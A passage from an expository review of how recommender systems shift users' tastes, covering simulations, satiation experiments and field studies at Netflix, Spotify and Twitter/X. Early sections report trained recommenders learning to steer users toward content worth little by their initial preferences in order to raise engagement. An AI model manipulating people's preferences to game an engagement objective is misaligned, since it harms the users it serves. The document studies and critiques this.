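The long-horizon recommender earned 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, with content that was worth nothing to users by their initial tastes. The short-sighted recommender had no incentive to change users' tastes, but it still pushed them towards the same part of the circle, though less strongly. By users' initial tastes, its recommendations were worth about a third of the engagement it recorded. Making a recommender short-sighted can remove its incentive to change tastes, but it may still change them considerably as a side effect. Krueger and colleagues also distinguish between having an incentive to change people and changing them as a side effect, and add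 that having no such incentive is often better than having an incentive to keep people as they are.

The penalty worked as intended, but it lowered engagement by 30% compared with the unpenalised long-horizon system. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few services would agree. The penalised system's high scores in the lower two rows are unsurprising, since its training target included those measures.

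When Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders on the learned model instead, the penalised recommender did almost as well as before. The learned model still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the unpenalised system's total over the three measures, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

### Users built to be steerable

All three groups simulated users whose tastes a recommender could move, and set up the simulations so that the recommender benefited from moving them. Krueger and colleagues say that the shift in their news service happens "by construction". Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the polarising reaction into their simulated users. Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to move tastes, and acknowledge that this won't be true of every real setting.

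These studies show that the incentive to steer users can exist and that ordinary training methods can find it without anyone intending it. They don't show how common steering is on real services. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) points out in its review of earlier work that simulations of recommenders are generally sensitive to modeling choices. The same algorithm could give a very different result if the simulated users resisted influence or got bored quickly.

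### Is the natural shift a safe standard?

Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare taste shifts under a recommender with those of a person who could see the whole catalogue and choose freely how their tastes develop. They use random recommendations as a substitute, because these remove the recommender's control over what the viewer sees next.

But a random feed is different from having no recommender, because people without one would search, ask friends or do something else. The simulated users had to choose an item from every set they saw, whereas most real people would soon leave a feed full of random videos. Random recommendations also change tastes. Under the mere-exposure rule, they would pull everyone towards the average of the catalogue, so a catalogue full of true crime would make an interest in true crime look natural.

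Boredom causes a different problem. Carroll and colleagues describe a preference in their model as whatever drives behaviour at that moment, which would include boredom. A viewer who has just seen ten cookery videos therefore has different preferences from the same viewer after a rest. Both safe standards describe someone less bored than the actual viewer, so another cookery video scores highly under them.

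Two examples from earlier sections show the effect. In the first, a viewer sees items A and B over four steps and tires of whatever is repeated. In the second, a listener hears either an overplayed favourite or an unfamiliar style twelve times. The natural taste is based on an assumed random feed that shows A and B equally often, and plays the new style one time in ten while the favourite stays at 0.5. Figures are rounded.

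| Value judged by | B, B, B, B | B, B, A, B | Old favourite | New style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current taste | 5.38 | 5.75 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Initial taste | 7.50 | 6.63 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Natural taste | 6.44 | 5.56 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Penalised score | 19.31 | 17.94 | 18.0 | 13.9 |

If engagement matches enjoyment, an unpenalised system that plans over the whole period makes the better choice in both cases. With the penalty, it shows B four times in one case and keeps playing the old favourite in the other. The penalty is meant to protect people from unwanted change, but here it would bore one person and prevent the other from acquiring a taste.

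A lighter penalty avoids this. If the two added terms each had a weight of one fifth, the system would make the better choice in both examples, but a penalty that weak might also allow some steering. Carroll and colleagues recognise that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will penalise some harmless policies. They also suggest treating a large departure from the safe shifts as a reason to investigate, which seems a better use of the standard than using it to train a system.

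Natural shifts are not always good, either. Someone developing a gambling habit may keep developing it under random recommendations, and a recommender that drew them away from gambling would be penalized for departing from that natural shift.

### Which of a person's preferences should count

Choosing whether to judge a feed by a person's initial, current or natural taste means deciding which version of that person has the authority to judge it. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight ways to decide and find a weakness in each.

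| What the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The taste of each moment, added up | It pays to create tastes that are easy to satisfy |
| The final taste, looking back | The system can win approval by changing the judge |
| The initial taste | People stay tied to tastes they might have outgrown |
| The tastes that would have developed without the system | The system won't help people improve on these, and may still influence them badly |
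| The taste of each moment, provided tastes develop as they would have without the system | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| The next response only | Clickbait, and a less capable system |
| One taste chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every taste the person could come to have, compared with doing nothing | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to the rule in the first row, which converts Bob. Judging by the initial taste would protect him, but *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems tied to people's past preferences become steadily more misaligned as values change. Judging by the initial taste also doesn't always prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although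 he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even if he was miserable.

For satiation, though, the first row gives the right answer. Adding up the enjoyment of each moment favours B, B, A, B. Judging by a rested viewer's taste favours B every time, and judging by the taste of a viewer thoroughly tired of B favours A every time. Someone who wants a break from cookery videos is still the same person, so there are no rival claims to weigh. A service using the rebounding model could therefore let satiation vary freely and restrict only changes in the base rewards, if it could tell the two apart in its data.

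Acquired tastes are harder because the person's earlier and later selves actually disagree. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story can make the same influence seem desirable, even with the same numbers. Suppose Bob's videos were operas. He hates the first, loves the rest and is glad he kept going. The rewards are still −100 and then 100, so we can't tell from the mathematics whether the system has educated Bob or exploited him.

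The strictest rule, in the last row, allows the system to act only if every version of Bob would consider the result at least as good as doing nothing. It would rule out both the conspiracy videos and the operas.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider that rule too conservative, since in practice it would often recommend doing nothing. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and propose to limit its amount. Their limit compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy. If the gap is the distance between the two at a given step, the system must satisfy two conditions:

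sum of the gaps over all steps ≤ B

gap at every step ≤ δ

B is a total budget for influence and δ is a cap. The baseline depends on the setting. For some services it might be minimal intervention, and for a teaching system it might be a human tutor, so that ordinary learning wouldn't use up the budget. Choosing a baseline for each setting is more flexible than treating random recommendations as natural everywhere.

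A small lasting change can use more of the budget than a larger temporary one. If the budget B is 5, a bout of satiation that opens a gap of 0.5 for three steps uses 1.5 of it. A lasting new taste that opens a gap of only 0.1 uses 0.1 at every step and exhausts the budget after 50 steps. Over a long enough period, the rule would forbid any permanent difference from the baseline, however small or welcome, unless the budget grew with time.

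Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the distance from the baseline, not the distance moved since the previous step. A listener who came to love opera over ten years could exceed it as easily as one who came to love it in a week. The limit also has to apply to each person separately, because the system that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained pushed left-wing users left and right-wing users right, so their average position might hardly have changed.

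Kanwal and Tran combine the budget with other conditions, including that people should still endorse the outcome when they look back on it. Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse his outcome, so the budget would have to protect him. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the sizes of B and δ, the measure of distance or the baseline. Setting these for a video service would require knowing how far and how fast people's tastes move when a feed repeats itself, and how much of the change disappears after a rest.

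## Controlled experiments on repetition, variety and habit

The modellers had to assume how quickly people tire of repetition and how much their enjoyment recovers after a break, but experiments can measure both. If researchers show the same items in different orders to two randomly assigned groups, any difference in enjoyment beyond chance must come from the order.

*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used comics to test the older assumption that each item has a fixed average reward. Four of the five researchers also built the rebounding model of satiation, which replaces that assumption.

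### Fifty comics in two orders

The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read 50 comics in under 30 minutes, rated their enjoyment of each from 1 to 9, and answered questions about the drawings to show they were paying attention. Of the 360 who finished, 316 passed these checks. The comics came from five series: a family strip, an office strip, a gag strip and two sets of political cartoons, one conservative and one liberal.

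In the main comparison, 40 people saw the series in rotation and 38 saw them in blocks, ten comics from one series and then ten from the next. Both groups read the same 50 comics, and the comics within each series stayed in the same order. If tastes were fixed, the two groups' ratings should have differed only by chance. The table gives the average rating in rotation minus the average rating in blocks. Heavy readers are those who read comics every day.

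| Series | All readers | Light readers | Heavy readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal cartoons | 0.57 | 1.48 | −0.66 |
| Conservative cartoons | 0.45 | 1.27 | −0.69 |
| Family | 0.29 | 0.78 | −0.39 |
| Gag | 0.13 | 0.64 | −0.56 |
| Office | 0.05 | 0.55 | −0.65 |

Rotation scored higher for the two political series and the family strip, with no clear difference for the other two. Liu and colleagues accepted a 10% risk of at least one false positive among the five tests. The result for the family strip would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5%.

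The evidence is also weaker than their confidence intervals suggest. The interval for the liberal cartoons runs from 0.30 to 0.84, but they calculated it by resampling individual ratings. Ten ratings from one person are not independent, because some people rate everything highly. The ranges they publish for total scores, 216 to 417 points in rotation and 201 to 427 in blocks, allow a rough correction. These ranges are too wide to be intervals for a group average, so they must describe the spread among individual readers, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 points in readers' average ratings. Over all five series, rotation was ahead by 0.30 points, but an interval based on the number of people instead of ratings runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the advantage could be due to chance.

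Blocks also tie each series to one part of the session. People reach the last series when they are tired of the whole task, which may lower its ratings even if they aren't tired of that series. Averaging over the five series largely removes this effect, but the figure for any single series may still reflect it.

The split between light and heavy readers holds up better. By the same rough correction, the light readers' average preference for rotation, 0.94 points, is still clear. There were only 33 heavy readers, so their preference for blocks, 0.59 points, could be chance, but the difference between the two groups probably isn't. Liu and colleagues suggest that light readers may still be exploring, or that the two groups satiate at different rates. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* (Galak, Kim and Redden, 2022) also finds that people differ, with enjoyment staying flat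 for some, declining steadily for others and dropping quickly for the rest. A service using the rebounding model would then need a separate satiation rate for each viewer, and a schedule based on the average viewer could suit few of them.

### Enjoyment at the time and satisfaction afterwards

The other participants either chose the next series themselves or received recommendations from one of four bandit algorithms. After the last comic, Liu and colleagues asked everyone whether the sequence had "captured your preferences well".

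| How the next comic was chosen | People | Average total, out of 450 | Satisfied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit: try the series briefly, then stay with the best | 39 | 324 | 77% |
| Upper confidence bound: favour series that score well or have few ratings | 40 | 324 | 75% |
| Self-selection by the reader | 74 | 319 | 81% |
| Rotation | 40 | 317 | 78% |
| Thompson sampling: choose in proportion to the chance of being best | 44 | 312 | 73% |
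| Greedy, with one choice in ten at random | 41 | 308 | 80% |
| Blocks | 38 | 302 | 63% |

Self-selection did best in hindsight but not in total enjoyment, and the mostly greedy algorithm came second from last on one measure and second on the other. These rankings are weak evidence that value at the time and value on reflection favour different recommenders. In a group of 40, one person's answer moves the percentage by 2.5 points, and only blocks, which came last on both measures, differed clearly from self-selection in hindsight. Liu and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory.

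Explore-then-commit tried the series for about six comics and then stayed with whichever had the best average. Its total was slightly higher than rotation's, which does not support the expectation that variety wins. However, the difference was only 0.16 points per comic, too small to show that sticking with a favourite is better. Finding a series that someone likes may have helped about as much as relieving them of repetition.

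People's judgments in hindsight also relied on a poor memory of their own enjoyment. In every group, they were right at least 90% of the time about whether they had read a comic. They were less accurate about whether they had rated a comic 5 or higher, with about 70% correct in most groups and 58% after blocks.

These ratings measure enjoyment, not engagement. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on each comic and finish all 50 to collect their full $7.50. The experiment therefore tests whether enjoyment depends on the order of the comics, but not whether bored readers would have clicked less or spent less time reading.

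### How fast enjoyment falls and returns

Psychologists use the term "hedonic decline" for a drop in enjoyment with repeated exposure. In *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline*, Galak and Redden (2018) group its causes into feedback from the body, changes in perception, and people's reflections on how much they have already had.

Enjoyment can decline quickly. Curmei and colleagues collect several results on 100-point scales. Enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute in, and enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. Students who had chosen a sticker and put it on an everyday object liked it 4.5 points less three days later. In the comics experiment, the average advantage of rotation over blocks is about 4 points on the same scale.

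Many such studies repeat the same item, but services such as X filter out posts the viewer has already seen, so satiation matters for these services mainly if it spreads from one item to others like it. Research on food suggests that it does. Redden's (2015) review chapter, *Desire over Time*, describes experiments in which people rate several foods, eat one until they want to stop, and then rate them all again. Liking drops most for the food they ate, but it also drops more for foods with the same flavour or texture than for other foods. By analogy, watching one cookery video would lower a viewer's response to the next, as it can in the models where a viewer has a single hidden state.

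How quickly people tire of something depends partly on how similar the items seem and how recent the last exposure feels. In one of Redden's experiments, everyone ate the same assortment of jelly beans, but those who saw labels naming the flavours tired of them more slowly than those who saw only the word "jellybean". Another team sped up an on-screen clock so that less time seemed to have passed since the last exposure, and people felt more satiated. A model that uses only the number of showings and the actual time between them would not capture either effect.

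The speed of recovery from satiation is harder to estimate. Redden cites one study in which people ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks without satiating, and another in which people heard the chorus of a favourite song 20 times and had apparently recovered little after three weeks. In the rebounding model, the meal's retention factor was at most 0.72 per day if less than a tenth of the satiation remained after a week, and the song's was at least 0.97 if more than half remained after three weeks. These fractions are assumptions, but no single retention factor comes close to fitting both cases. A service that assumed viewers recover from a song as quickly as from a meal would repeat the song far too soon.

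A half-hour session can show that order matters and how steeply enjoyment falls at first. It can't show whether a taste has faded temporarily or permanently, because that becomes clear only when the person returns after a rest. Even the direction of change may differ over a longer period. In a study that Redden describes, people who ate an unfamiliar yogurt every day for a week expected to like it less but came to like it more. Results from 50 comics in one sitting therefore can't be used to predict the effects of using a feed for years. Predicting those would require repeated sessions with breaks of different lengths.

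People predict their own satiation badly, so asking them what they want doesn't solve the problem. In experiments, they enjoyed a massage for longer when it included breaks, but chose one without breaks. They also expected to tire of a weekly snack more than they did, which would lead them to ask for more variety than they needed.

Variety can also lead people to consume too much. When researchers varied the food across a four-course meal, people ate over 40% more. If a varied feed works the same way, viewers will enjoy each video more but also watch for longer, because satiation is one reason people stop. A better rotation could therefore increase both engagement and enjoyment at the time, yet leave a viewer who wanted to be in bed by eleven less happy with the evening the next morning.

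### Skipping through videos to escape boredom

Viewers can get variety by skipping, without waiting for a service to supply it. In *Fast-Forward to Boredom*, University of Toronto psychologists Tam and Inzlicht (2024) report seven experiments with 1,223 people, testing whether boredom makes viewers skip and whether skipping relieves the boredom.

In the first experiment, 140 adults spent ten minutes with a set of eight boring videos and ten minutes with a set of eight interesting ones, and could skip to the next video whenever they liked. The median viewer skipped eight times in the boring set and four times in the interesting one. Satisfaction was 2.8 out of 7 for the boring set and 5.1 for the interesting one. A service that counted videos started would therefore have recorded more activity for the boring set. Total viewing time can't be compared, because both sessions were fixed at ten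 minutes.

Most people expect skipping to reduce boredom. When Tam and Inzlicht described the next two experiments to 231 students, the students predicted boredom of 4.6 out of 7 if they couldn't switch and 3.6 if they could, and 81% preferred having the option. In the five experiments that tested whether it does reduce boredom, each participant had one session with switching and one without, in random order. The effect size, *d*, is the difference in boredom measured in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small.

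| What people could switch between | Participants | Boredom without switching | Boredom with switching | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven short videos, or one long one without switching | 159 students | 3.26 | 3.72 | 0.25 |
| Parts of a 50-minute video | 166 students | 3.02 | 3.47 | 0.23 |
| Anything on YouTube | 174 students | 2.49 | 2.74 | 0.16 |
| Seven short articles, or one long one without switching | 178 adults | 2.57 | 2.58 | 0.01 |
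| Fourteen short videos, or one long one without switching | 175 adults | 2.38 | 2.40 | 0.01 |

Being free to switch made students slightly more bored, although they had predicted the opposite. It also lowered their satisfaction by about 0.4 points in the first two of these experiments. On YouTube, satisfaction was the same either way, and the difference in boredom disappeared when the analysis included readings from the start of the session and the break. Before the YouTube session without switching, students had unlimited time to choose their one video and took about two minutes on average, so careful choice may explain some of the advantage of not switching.

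The effect disappeared in the last two experiments, whose participants were 36 and 41 years old on average. These participants were more bored in whichever session came second, by 0.39 to 0.47 points, about as large as the effect switching had on students. They may have been tiring of the experiment. Tam and Inzlicht also suggest that a single video seems duller to someone who has just had fourteen to choose from, because people who began with switching felt more strongly that they were missing other videos.

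The comics readers finished each comic before moving on, whereas switching interrupts a video partway through. This difference could explain why variety helped in the comics experiment but switching made the students more bored. Tam and Inzlicht attribute the added boredom to the loss of attention and meaning when viewers switch. If they are right, designers of a feed can't rely on viewers to overcome their own satiation by skipping whatever bores them.

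### Paying people to use their phones less

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) studies two forces that can keep people on their phones even when they are bored or satiated. One is habit formation, in which using an app today increases the desire to use it later. The other is a self-control problem, in which people use the app more than they would have chosen in advance.

In 2020 they installed an app on the Android phones of about 2,000 American adults to record time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The 1,933 people in the analysis spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these before the experiment began.

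To measure habit, the economists offered a random quarter of them $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with people who received no offer. After the payments ended, it was still 19 minutes a day lower for the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower for the three weeks after that. If past use had no influence on present use, the difference should have disappeared when the payments stopped.

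To measure self-control, the researchers gave a separately chosen 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, which took effect the next day. Using it was optional and unpaid, but 89% set a limit tight enough to restrict them at some point. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone who already used the apps exactly as much as they intended would have no reason to give up money for it.

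Allcott and colleagues combine the two results in a model with a stock of habit:

next habit stock = ρ × (habit stock + use)

They estimate ρ at about 0.30 from the way the effect of the payments faded. An extra minute of daily use in one three-week period then directly adds about 0.34 minutes in the next, 0.10 in the one after, and so on, for a total of 0.49. Those added minutes strengthen the habit in turn, so that in the long run:

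total effect = direct effect ÷ (1 − 0.49)

The limits initially reduced use by 24 minutes a day. Dividing by 0.51 gives the estimated use due to self-control problems, which is 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use. About half of that is the direct effect of temptation, and the other half is habit amplifying it. Habit alone isn't necessarily a loss to the user, since it may reflect learning or time invested in something worthwhile.

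Allcott and colleagues observed the 16% directly, but the 31% is an extrapolation, and one result counts against it. By the model's equations, the effect of the limits should have grown to about 41 minutes a day by the last three weeks as the old habit wore off, but in the last week it was 19 minutes. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to keep to the limits. On the other hand, their estimate assumes that the limits removed all self-control problems, and most of their alternative assumptions give a larger share.

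Either figure shows a gap between engagement and people's considered judgement, but the lost value per minute appears to be small. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better, with no clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The limits had no clear effect on the index. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy paper, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year in total. They cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to its American users. Self-control problems also affect people very unevenly, adding less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

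These results are consistent with the experiments on satiation, because a person can tire of each kind of video within an evening and still become more attached to the app over several weeks. But Allcott and colleagues didn't ask how much people enjoyed individual sessions, so they can't tell whether people had stopped enjoying the app during the unwanted minutes or were still enjoying it but would rather have been asleep.

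The experiment also doesn't show how much of the habit the recommenders caused, because it changed the incentives and the limits but left the feeds alone. Its measure of use included web browsers and messages from friends, and its data come from before short video became so popular. It therefore doesn't bear on the March 2026 ruling that, according to the policy paper, found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. Measuring what a feed itself adds would require giving randomly chosen people a different feed.

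## Evidence from services in use

Services can give different feeds to millions of randomly chosen people, and a few have published the results. They also keep records covering months or years, long enough for someone to tire of a song and come back to it. Neither kind of evidence directly shows whether people were glad they had watched or heard something, so some researchers have asked them.

### Looking for boredom in a listening log

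People often replay songs, so music is a good place to look for boredom. Kapoor, Subbian and colleagues (2015), in *Just in Time Recommendations*, assume that a listener alternates between two states with each familiar song: sensitization, when the listener returns to it after short gaps, and boredom, when the gaps are long. The log contains only the times of the plays, so the model has to infer the states. If the gaps between someone's plays of a song were 1, 1, 2, 12 and 15 sessions, the model would probably infer that the person was keen at first and then got bored.

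The records come from Last.fm, a music service, and cover about 1,000 people up to May 2009. Kapoor (2014) gives the details in a doctoral thesis, *Models of Dynamic User Preferences and their Applications to Recommendation and Retention*. Kapoor fitted the model to the first three months of each person's listening and tested it on the fourth. Kapoor measured time in sessions, which end when the person stops listening for more than six hours. A song counts as familiar if the person played it at least three times in the first three months. The 687 people in the fitted data had an average of 224 familiar songs each.

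Most songs had too few plays to model separately, so Kapoor sorted listener-song pairs into 25 groups by how often the listener played the song. In the fitted model, the longer a spell of interest or boredom has lasted, the more likely it is to end. Favourite songs have longer spells of interest and shorter spells of boredom.

The model predicted the gap before the next play better than simpler models did. Its error was 0.98 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 1.19 for a model in which each group of songs comes back at a constant rate. If the logarithms are natural, an error of 0.98 is a factor of about 2.7, so when the model predicts a gap of ten sessions, the real gap could easily be four or twenty-seven.

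Kapoor also had the model choose ten familiar songs for each session in the fourth month and compared them with what the person played.

| How the method chooses songs | Songs on the list that the person played, out of ten | Share of the familiar songs played that were on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Two-state model | 1.6 | 21% |
| By past plays, with recent ones counting for more | 1.3 | 18% |
| By average number of plays | 1.1 | 12% |
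| By patterns shared with other listeners (matrix factorisation) | 0.7 | 13% |

The two-state model's advantage seems to come mostly from recommending songs again after a break in listening. It classified only 23% of the familiar songs people played as being in a current spell of interest, and the rest as returning after a break. On the returning songs, 5% of the model's recommendations were right, compared with 2% for the method that favours recent plays. The two methods did almost equally well on the other songs. This comparison favours the two-state model because its own classification determines which songs count as returning.

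The researchers use "boredom" to mean long gaps between plays, and they did not ask listeners how they felt. A song that someone plays only on Sunday runs would have long gaps even if they never tired of it. *Novelty Learning via Collaborative Proximity Filtering*, a follow-up that Kumar (2016) wrote with one of the same researchers, uses an even looser definition. It counts any change in musical taste from one session to the next as a sign of boredom, so switching from dance music at the gym to jazz at dinner would count.

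Another test in the thesis is better evidence that tastes changed. Kapoor compared a year of listening by 957 people with that of simulated listeners who had fixed tastes and picked artists at random in proportion to a real person's average listening. Real listeners were more likely than simulated ones to return to an artist just after leaving. After a moderate break they were less likely to return, and after a long break they came closer to the simulated rate but stayed below it. The longer they had been listening to an artist, the more likely they were to leave. Satiation followed by partial recovery would produce this pattern, but fixed tastes would not.

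### When the offer changes instead of the taste

A play depends on the service as well as the listener:

expected plays = number of offers × chance of a play when offered

Suppose a service offers someone a song ten times in March and the person plays it eight times. In April the person plays it four times. The person may have tired of the song and played it four times out of ten offers, or the service may have offered it only five times to a person who still plays it 80% of the time. We can't distinguish these cases from a log of plays alone. If plays recover in May, the person may enjoy the song again after a break from it, or a playlist may have offered it more often.

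For the comparison with simulated listeners, Kapoor tried to remove songs that the service had chosen. If a song started within five seconds of the previous one ending, Kapoor assumed it was playing automatically and dropped it. The filter is sensible, but it also removes most of an album that someone deliberately put on and keeps a radio song that started because the listener skipped the one before.

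An earlier technical report, *Models for Dynamic User Preferences and Their Applications* (Kapoor, 2013), suggests a better distinction, between songs that people searched for and songs that came up in a radio stream. A drop in searches for an old favourite is fairly good evidence of lost interest, because a listener can search for a song whether or not the service recommends it. Even so, a film or a concert may prompt people to search for a song, and they may stop searching once that prompt is gone.

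A record of every offer would help but wouldn't solve the problem, because the recommender chooses who gets them. Suppose 100 people each play a song 80% of the time when the service offers it. Half of them then tire of it, and their rate falls to 20%. If the recommender detects this and stops offering them the song, the other half will still play it 80% of the time. The log will then show no fall in the response to offers, although half the original audience has tired of the song. If the service had kept offering it to everyone, the rate would have fallen to 50%.

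Random assignment removes this difficulty, because chance decides who gets which recommendations.

### Better recommendations at Netflix

The strongest evidence that engagement and satisfaction can rise together comes from Netflix. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analyse an experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers that ran for 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was on the first day, while the other had the version most members use, including each improvement as Netflix released it. The table shows how the second group differed from the first.

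| Measure, per member | Difference |
|---|---|
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Total plays | +0.62% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Titles watched for a substantial time on the first day | +1.3% |
| Titles given a thumbs-up | +0.57% |

These effects are small, but they come from two months of routine work on a mature system. Aridor and colleagues cite an estimate that returning to the main algorithm of ten years ago would reduce the number of days on which viewers play something by 4%. The improvement in this experiment is about a twentieth of that.

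Recommendations and viewing also moved away from the biggest hits. Most of the shift went to moderately popular titles, which rank below the top 5% but in the upper half of the catalogue, and very little went to the most obscure ones. Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender suggests hits when it has too little evidence about a member's tastes. Someone who would have enjoyed a lesser-known thriller gets offered a blockbuster and may watch nothing. As the system infers more from the same data, it can offer the thriller. It still can't recommend obscure titles well, because too few people have watched them.

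Better prediction plausibly helps viewers in this case. Members found more titles that they stayed with and more that they liked, and the benefits held steady or grew over the 60 days. Thumbs-down ratings for each title played showed no clear change, whereas they would probably have risen if the newer recommender had merely held people's attention with titles they disliked.

The average play didn't improve, however. The share of titles that got a thumbs-up fell, as did the share that people watched for at least 30 minutes. The shares watched for 15 or 45 minutes didn't change measurably, nor did the ratio of positive to negative ratings. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the additional plays bring the average down, because people tend to like each additional title less. For example, a member who used to play ten titles and like six might now play twelve and like seven. The share they like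 falls from 60% to 58%, but they have found one more title they like. Whether they are better off depends on what they would have done instead of watching the extra title they didn't like.

The two measures of satisfaction are also fairly rough. Netflix asks for a rating only after someone has watched for long enough, so the ratings leave out people who give up early. "Completing" a title means watching it for 15, 30 or 45 minutes, or to the end if it is shorter, so a two-hour film can count as completed when someone has watched less than half of it. The improvements included new weights on plays, viewing time and ratings in the system's training, so the experiment tests better prediction and a changed target together. All six researchers worked at Netflix during the project.

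These results don't measure whether members' preferences changed. Members might have played a wider range of titles because the recommender matched their existing tastes better, or because the variety kept them from getting bored. Comparing the two groups' totals can't distinguish these explanations. To do that, researchers would have to track how people respond to the same kind of title as they see more of it.

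### A podcast shelf at Spotify

An experiment at Spotify followed listeners for two and a half months after their recommendations had returned to normal, which helps to distinguish changes in their tastes from changes in what they were offered. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in April and May 2019, each user had a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. About half the users, chosen at random, got podcasts that a neural network selected mainly from their music history. The others got the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country.

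Personal recommendations increased the number of people who tried a podcast by 36% and the number of podcast streams per user by 29%. All of the increase in streams came from new listeners. People who would have listened to podcasts either way streamed slightly fewer when the recommendations were personal.

Personal recommendations also narrowed what each person heard. Holtz and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which is zero when someone listens to only one category and rises as their listening spreads more evenly over more categories. Among people who played a podcast, entropy was 11.5% lower with the personal shelf. The estimate is nearly the same, 11.3%, for those who would have listened with either shelf, which suggests that the drop did not come from the personal shelf attracting people with narrower interests. Listeners also became more different from one another, by about 6%.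 The personal shelf might be full of true crime for one person and comedy for another, whereas the popular shelf gave everyone in a demographic group the same mixture.

The differences shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some disappeared. A lasting new taste would have persisted when the shelf changed, so most of the effect must have come from what Spotify put in front of people. Someone who saw only a log from those two weeks could have concluded that the recommender had narrowed people's tastes. Streams from parts of the app other than the shelf rose by 10%, and their variety fell by about 3%. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations can affect what people look for themselves, though some listeners may just have found a show on the shelf and returned to it through their library.

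Two weeks is too short to rule out slower changes in taste. The shelf also disappeared as soon as someone played or followed a podcast, so nobody had time to get tired of it. Holtz and colleagues say they don't consider whether personal recommendations made users better off. More people found a podcast they wanted to start, which is probably a benefit. But an earlier study they cite found that Spotify users with more varied listening were less likely to leave, so narrower listening may drive some users away, an effect that a two-week count of streams would miss. That link is only a correlation, and varied listeners may differ from others in many ways.

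### Tweets that people engage with and tweets that they want

A comparison of Twitter's engagement-based feed with what users said they wanted gave a less favourable result. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm had chosen for each person, covering the screen while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in a single random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

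The tweets the algorithm chose expressed moderately more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers with a lower opinion of that side. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. But Milli and colleagues found that users didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected.

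So engagement and what people say they want differ here, at least for political tweets. The algorithm's tweets made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier. Milli and colleagues had predicted more happiness but less anger, sadness and anxiety, reasoning that a company would want its users to come back in a good mood.

The researchers also built a third feed from the collected tweets that each person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the reader's existing views. Someone worried about echo chambers might not consider it an improvement, even though it matches people's stated wishes better.

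A more recent study compares posts with people's values instead of their wishes. *Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, describes research on 715 American users of X, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026. The accounts people followed mostly expressed values that matched their own, but the algorithm more often promoted posts whose values conflicted with theirs. The posts people replied to also tended to conflict with their values. If people reply to such posts, a system that learns from replies will show them more, even if their tastes don't change and no one is trying to influence them.

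The Twitter audit is a snapshot, so it can't establish whether boredom contributed to the gap. Someone who doesn't want more political tweets may never have liked them, or may have enjoyed them at first and then grown bored. Telling these cases apart would require asking the same person repeatedly.

The Netflix and Twitter results are compatible because the studies make different comparisons. Aridor and colleagues compare one engagement-trained recommender with a slightly better one, while Milli and colleagues compare an engagement-trained ranking with no ranking. The services also differ. Netflix members choose a film or series from a page of titles and can rate it afterwards. Twitter's algorithm counted a reply or two minutes of lingering as a success, and an infuriating tweet can produce both. Better prediction helps viewers when the predicted response usually comes from liking something,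 which seems to be true more often of choosing a film than of replying to a political tweet.

### Forty per cent more time on X

In December 2026, news reports described a large rise in engagement on X. Spider's Web attributes the figures to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Charts of the Week* (Sternstein, 2026), in the firm's newsletter, bases them on estimates by the data company SensorTower.

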